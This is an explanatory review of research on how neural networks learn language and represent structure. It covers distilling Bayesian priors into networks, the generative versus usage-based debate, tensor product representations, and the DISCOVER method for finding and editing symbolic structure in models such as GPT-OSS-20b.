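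In their 2025 Nature Communications paper, McCoy and Griffiths moved on to syntax. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One rule allows one or more copies of AB, giving AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. If A is a preposition and B a noun phrase, the rule matches English strings such as "under the vase on the table in the library". The prior favours languages with short definitions. It comes largely from *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022), which presents a Bayesian learner that can work out many such rules from ten examples or fewer.

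McCoy and Griffiths tested their network, an LSTM, on the same 56 languages as the Bayesian learner, all of which they had excluded from the meta-learning. The network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while a standard LSTM needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes.

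This speed let McCoy and Griffiths train the network on English, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian learner. They used the same kind of speech to children as Yedetore and colleagues. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between, so lower is better. In the 2023 preprint, the network with the distilled prior scored 19.67, only slightly better than the standard network's 19.75. The gap was larger with less data. When small networks were trained on one thirty-second of the text, distillation lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

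The prior includes rules that repeat a unit any number of times. As one would expect, it also usually helped the network with sentences that have several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Leaving such sentences out of one grammar test almost removed the network's advantage (73.3% versus 73.2%).

In *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, Bowers (2025) agrees that rapid learning of English would be an important result but denies that the simulations show it. The English results do seem too modest to explain how children learn so quickly. They are better evidence that a network can take on a strong bias and still handle ordinary language.

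### Is it really a prior?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, dispute the claim about formal languages too. A Bayesian prior keeps influencing the learner as the data come in, whereas distillation only moves the network to a good starting point. After that, the network is trained only to fit the data, and nothing in its training objective favors simpler rules.

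McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about fifty more, the network fitted its training strings increasingly well but got worse at predicting new ones, most clearly in languages with many different strings. A Bayesian learner with a suitable prior would normally resist this overfitting.

They also criticize the scoring, which considered only the 25 most common strings of each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The network got a perfect score after training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As. But it could correctly predict the end of a string only up to 38 As, and for longer strings it predicted the end too early. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any length.

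This limit would almost never matter on the test data for this language. There, a string has a one in three chance of ending after each added A and B, so strings with more than 38 As have a total probability of (2/3)³⁸, or about one in five million. Even when trained on just ten strings with at most four As, the network was correct up to 51 As. Its starting weights therefore clearly carry a useful bias, though it has not learned to count without limit. The comparison with the standard network also holds, since both had the same design and the same short training. The claim that distillation reproduces a Bayesian learner is harder to defend.

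Other work suggests the general approach has wider uses. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used distillation to help networks learn new concepts from a few examples. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tested a simpler method, which trains Transformers on formal languages before natural text and doesn't use meta-learning. In a model with a billion weights, this reduced prediction error more than the same amount of extra natural text did.

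McCoy and Griffiths say they use meta-learning only as a tool for giving a network a chosen bias. This doesn't mean that children acquire their biases the same way. Even if such a network learned as fast as a child, a different bias might work equally well. They propose distilling several rival biases into separate networks, training them all on what children hear, and seeing which learns most like a child. That could narrow the possibilities, but researchers would still need evidence from children to choose among the biases that worked.

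### Generative and usage-based linguistics

These experiments bear on a long dispute. Generative linguists, following Chomsky, think innate expectations about formal structure guide children's learning. Usage-based linguists think structure emerges from the statistics of the language people hear and use. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models cannot replace linguistic theory but show that usage-based approaches can work.

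McCoy replied in the commentary that the models are compatible with both traditions. The syllable network is an example of a generative theory inside a neural network. Standard models only partly support the usage-based view, because they usually learn from far more text than children hear and perform worse when trained on realistic amounts. One of the main reasons for proposing innate structure is to explain how children learn language from so little.

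Optimality Theory treats some kinds of language as impossible, but the syllable network could learn them if it had far more data, so the theory's strict ban became a matter of probability. McCoy suggests that the network may be a mixture of the two traditions, or that the generative theory may be an idealized description of a system that actually works in degrees.

In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that language models could embody generative theories and support further work on the question. But they do not think the models' success supports both sides equally. The models grew out of the connectionist and distributional traditions, whose methods learn about words from the contexts they appear in. A connectionist from the 1980s could feel vindicated by them more easily than a generative linguist could. If the models turned out to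 have learned the structures generative linguists propose, Futrell and Mahowald would consider that a striking victory for the generative side.

They also question how broadly the early question-formation results apply, citing a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues in which networks learned the hierarchical rule from the 2018 training data when given a different, more realistic training goal. This finding seriously challenges the idea that tree structure must be built in, but it does not account for the 2023 results, because those networks learned to predict real speech to children and still relied heavily on word order.

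Some linguists think this research is misguided. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that LLMs easily pick up patterns based on linear order, whereas children process language in a fundamentally different way, so we can learn nothing useful about human language from the models. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a learner can be informative even if it is not limited to human languages. They point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as well and as quickly as the real language.

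McCoy's views are closer to Futrell and Mahowald's than the titles of their papers suggest. McCoy has shown that researchers can put a generative theory into a network, while Futrell and Mahowald are mainly impressed by networks that succeeded without anyone doing so. Finding out whether those networks developed similar structures on their own means examining their internal vectors, which McCoy has studied separately.

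## Looking for symbols inside neural networks

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). They add up to (4, 3) in either order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. A network that worked this way could not tell who was chasing whom, yet LLMs can. To do so, a network must bind each word to its position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

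A network could use separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but then it would need a new vector for every combination of word and position, and what it learned about one combination wouldn't help with another. Smolensky's 1990 method, the tensor product representation (TPR), builds the combinations from reusable parts.

### Tensor product representations

Smolensky calls the elements of a structure fillers and their positions roles. In the fraction 3/7, the filler 3 has the role of numerator and the filler 7 has the role of denominator. Every filler and every role has its own vector. In the version McCoy uses, the vector for the whole structure is

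E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for one filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second and arranges the results in a grid. Σ adds the grids together. W is a set of weights that turns the total into a vector of the length the network uses, and b is a fixed vector added to every result.

In the same example, let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, 2). The verb can be left out because it has the same role in both sentences. A semicolon separates the two rows of each grid below.

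| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1, 1; 2, 2 | 3, 3; 1, 1 |
| Object | 3, 6; 1, 2 | 1, 2; 2, 4 |
| Total | 4, 7; 3, 4 | 4, 5; 3, 5 |

The totals now differ. If W just puts the rows end to end and b is zero, the two sentences become (4, 7, 3, 4) and (4, 5, 3, 5).

A process called unbinding recovers the words. With these roles, doubling the first column and subtracting the second gives the subject. For the first sentence this is (8 − 7, 6 − 4), or (1, 2), which is "cats". For the second it is (8 − 5, 6 − 5), or (3, 1), which is "dogs". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

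In a real network, W would usually stretch and rotate everything, so a person would see no pattern in the numbers. The geometry would still be there, and later layers could use it. In slides for a June 2025 talk, McCoy (2025) compared symbolic structures to classical painting, vectors to Jackson Pollock's work, and TPRs to pointillism, in which small dots of paint form a recognizable picture.

### DISCOVER

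Smolensky proposed TPRs as something people could design into a network, but he also raised the possibility that networks might learn them without help. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested this with a method that McCoy now calls DISCOVER:

1. Propose a set of fillers and roles. For a list of digits, the fillers could be the digits and the roles their positions counting from the left.
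2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the TPR for each input is as close as possible to the network's own vector.
3. Put the fitted vectors in place of the network's own.
4. Run the rest of the network without retraining it, and check whether the output is still right.

A TPR with the wrong roles usually fails this test. As a control, the researchers try a "bag of words", which gives every element the same role and so ignores order.

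The 2018 paper, which appeared at a conference in 2019, began with recurrent networks that read up to six digits and then repeated them. For networks that read from left to right, roles that counted from both ends of the list kept accuracy above 99%. Counting only from the left gave 87%, and counting only from the right gave 11%. Imitating networks that combined the digits along the branches of a tree required roles based on tree positions. No set of roles worked for networks that read in both directions, but those networks had themselves repeated only 83% of lists correctly.

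The results for real sentences were less encouraging. The researchers tested four existing systems for turning sentences into vectors, and a bag of words approximated those vectors nearly as well as any structured set of roles. They suspected that the systems stored the words along with patchy information about structure, perhaps because their training seldom required more.

In 2020 Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky used fitted TPRs to edit a network's vectors and change its output. McCoy's 2022 dissertation included early versions of the list experiments that the four published in August 2026 in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

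### From lists to LLMs

For the 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. Roles based on each letter's position from both ends gave an average accuracy of more than 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task. The exception was reversal by a Transformer that had to compress the whole list into a single vector, where the average was 97.3%.

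The bag of words did badly on all three tasks. It did much better on networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order makes no difference. The researchers also checked whether DISCOVER succeeds merely by having more roles. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours gives 729 roles, while counting from both ends gives 21, but the neighbour scheme was less accurate for all four kinds of network at copying, reversing and interleaving.

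LLMs are harder to test because they produce a vector for every token at every layer. The researchers started with the full stop at the end of a sentence. The LLMs they studied read from left to right, so the full stop is the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. For each of seven LLMs, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector. These networks were always right for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", even when the researchers replaced the vector with a TPR that used the roles of subject, verb and object.

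For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on syntax, even when the separate network had to produce a syntactic tree. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly the order of the words.

A separate network might also use information that the LLM itself ignores. To rule this out, the researchers put TPRs inside GPT-OSS-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has made public. They tested it on six tasks:

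- **Arithmetic:** working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Code:** predicting the output of a short Python program.
- **Language:** three separate tasks, which were making a sentence passive, changing it from past to present, and turning it into a question.

They replaced the vectors for every part of the prompt that varied, at all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS write its answer. The best results came from assuming that each token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task. GPT-OSS was then almost as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Assuming that each vector held only its own token worked less well.

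### Editing the vectors

Because a TPR is a sum, researchers can subtract one part and add another. In one test, GPT-OSS had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To move "polite" to the subject, the researchers changed the vectors as follows:

new vector = old vector − W(f_polite ⊗ r_object) + W(f_polite ⊗ r_subject)

Here r_object is the role of an adjective describing the object, and r_subject is the role of one describing the subject. If the edit works, GPT-OSS should answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". Moving adjectives in this way worked 98% of the time. In arithmetic, the researchers changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, and the answer usually changed from −14 to −34, as it should. Across 31 types of edit, the average accuracy was 90.3%.

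Editing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a different position worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors but to spread information about structure across more tokens.

The edits might have been changing only a word's place in the order, so the researchers compared two sentences:

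- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to describe the librarian shifts it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change differs between them. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. With sentences like these, it worked at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses ("the miner who the professor stops"), the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time, although the right one still did much better. GPT-OSS is clearly sensitive to grammatical structure, but word order seems to matter too.

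### Combinations DISCOVER had not seen

None of this proves that the networks use reusable parts, because DISCOVER can learn an unrelated vector for each combination of a filler and a role. McCoy and his co-authors showed this with an artificial system that gave every combination its own random vector. DISCOVER imitated the system well on combinations from the training data but failed completely on new ones.

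They therefore repeated the experiments without showing DISCOVER certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place. The networks had seen these combinations, so the experiments tested whether DISCOVER could predict how the networks would represent them. If DISCOVER placed all the other items correctly, it could still place n unfamiliar items correctly 1/n! of the time by guessing, or one time in six for three items.

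DISCOVER did clearly better than this in most cases. The exceptions were the ordinary Transformer on the interleaving task, the first layer of some of the LLMs, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In the trials used to choose settings for arithmetic, the best accuracy with two unseen combinations was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Noise may explain such failures, as the researchers say, but the best evidence for reusable parts is still missing in arithmetic, even though DISCOVER could imitate and edit the vectors there.

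Several of the successes also needed an adjustment that discourages DISCOVER from using more dimensions than necessary. When the researchers chose the adjustment's strength using three of the LLMs, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The result still holds, because the adjustment contains no information about the missing combinations. But the need for it shows that fitting familiar examples well is not enough to find the underlying pattern.

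The researchers acknowledge other limits of the method. They have to propose the roles themselves, and a successful set may contain more information than the network uses. They looked at only one LLM on the six tasks, which all had narrow formats and could be solved by a simple program. The other major ways to encode symbols in vectors are also special cases of the formula above, so DISCOVER can't tell which of them a network uses.

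It also does not explain how networks produce these vectors, since most have no component that calculates a tensor product. McCoy and his co-authors compare themselves to biologists who describe a finished feather without studying how it grows.

### One explanation for several methods

TPRs might also explain why other methods for studying networks work. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted TPRs to small recurrent networks and six larger language and embedding models. (An embedding model turns a text into a single vector.) The small networks copied or reversed lists of six numbers, and the larger models read sentences such as "The actor will see the chef". Zhang and McCoy then used the fitted TPRs to reproduce four existing methods.

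**Analogies.** Subtracting one vector from another often gives a difference that also holds for other pairs. In a TPR, changing the second number in a list from 1 to 5 always has the same effect, because everything else cancels out:

E(2, 5, 7) − E(2, 1, 7) = W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂) = E(3, 5, 0) − E(3, 1, 0)

Differences calculated from the TPRs worked at least as well as those taken from the networks.

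A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as the subject of a sentence, from a vector. Unbinding extracts the same kind of information, so Zhang and McCoy could calculate a probe's weights without training it. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and their accuracy dropped in the same places.

**Sparse autoencoders** are networks that break a vector down into a few features from a large collection, ideally features that people can interpret. Zhang and McCoy made versions with one feature for each combination of a filler and a role. These accounted for about 96% of the variation in the vectors on average, slightly less than trained sparse autoencoders did.

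In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from a model's processing of one sentence into its processing of another to see whether the output changes. Zhang and McCoy used a TPR to calculate the difference between the two vectors, and got almost exactly the same effects in all three LLMs they tested.

This is a neat result, but a looser theory could explain much of it. Many researchers already assume that a network's vector is a sum of vectors for separate concepts, which would also explain why analogies and probes work. TPRs also explain how the concepts are arranged. However, the sentences all had the same form, and the TPRs fitted the LLMs less closely than they fitted the embedding models. It is not yet known whether TPRs could explain the success of these methods on ordinary text.

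### Three positions on symbols

The 2026 findings bear on the argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn started. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions:

- **Eliminativism:** theories of the mind can do without symbols, which are at best a rough and often misleading description of what a network does.
- **Implementationalism:** a network can behave like a symbol system only by running one internally. This was Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.
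- **Limitivism:** networks come close to being symbol systems but only approximate them in practice. They would match one exactly only in some limit, such as endless training or no noise. Smolensky proposed this in 1988.

McCoy and his co-authors choose limitivism. They reject eliminativism because editing the symbolic structure in a network changes its behaviour in the expected way. They reject implementationalism because the edits sometimes fail, whereas they would always work in a true symbol system. This second argument is weaker, since some of the failures could come from choosing slightly wrong roles or fitting the vectors imperfectly.

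The full stops provide better evidence. The separate network correctly reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from DISCOVER's imitations of those vectors. It had been trained only on the real vectors, so it must have learned to rely on a structure that they contain in a noisy form and that DISCOVER reproduced cleanly.

McCoy and his co-authors suggest that departures from strict symbols could even help networks combine rules with the vaguer, statistical aspects of language.

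### Why do networks still fail on new combinations?

Networks often have trouble with new combinations, which they should handle easily if they build their vectors from reusable parts. In a 2020 study, Najoung Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

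McCoy and his co-authors reply that a network might develop well-structured vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training data. Their example is word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word in a table. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is reportedly close to "queen". (Later researchers have questioned this, but the example doesn't depend on it.) If the training text had never included "queen", the system could not have learned a suitable vector for it, however well structured the other vectors were.

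This shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that they have the same explanation in an LLM, which calculates its vectors as it reads instead of looking them all up in a table. The researchers leave that question for future work. The test with unseen combinations can't answer it, because only DISCOVER was missing those combinations. TPRs in trained networks explain how the networks can handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but they don't provide the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

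### What this means for the mind

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, considered the same debate by looking at what networks can do. McCoy was one of the five authors, who contributed equally. They discuss three abilities that people have taken as signs of symbols in the mind: combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing an unlimited number of new sentences, and learning quickly from a few examples.

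They argue that modern networks do about as well as people when judged by the same standards. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training text, and prior distillation lets a network learn formal languages from few examples. They still see a gap in how well networks combine ideas, and note that a change in capitalization can make an LLM respond unsafely to a dangerous request, though people are not perfectly systematic either.

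They conclude that these abilities no longer show that the mind works with symbols. Symbols remain useful for describing the problems minds have to solve, such as learning a grammar, while networks may give a better account of how minds solve them. They also point out that LLMs learn from language and code, which are products of symbolic systems.

The 2026 paper gives symbols a larger role. If networks have these abilities partly because they have learned approximate symbols, their success is a much weaker reason to doubt that people use symbols too. The 2025 paper had allowed for this. Its view was that the truth probably lies somewhere between networks that run symbol systems and networks that have nothing to do with them, and it called for more research into how networks work inside.

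Neither paper settles whether people are born with symbols. The 2026 study shows that networks can develop approximate symbols through learning, but children have far less language to learn from than LLMs and might still need some innate structure. McCoy and his co-authors also suggest looking for TPRs in recordings of brain activity, which DISCOVER could in principle analyse the same way as a network's vectors.
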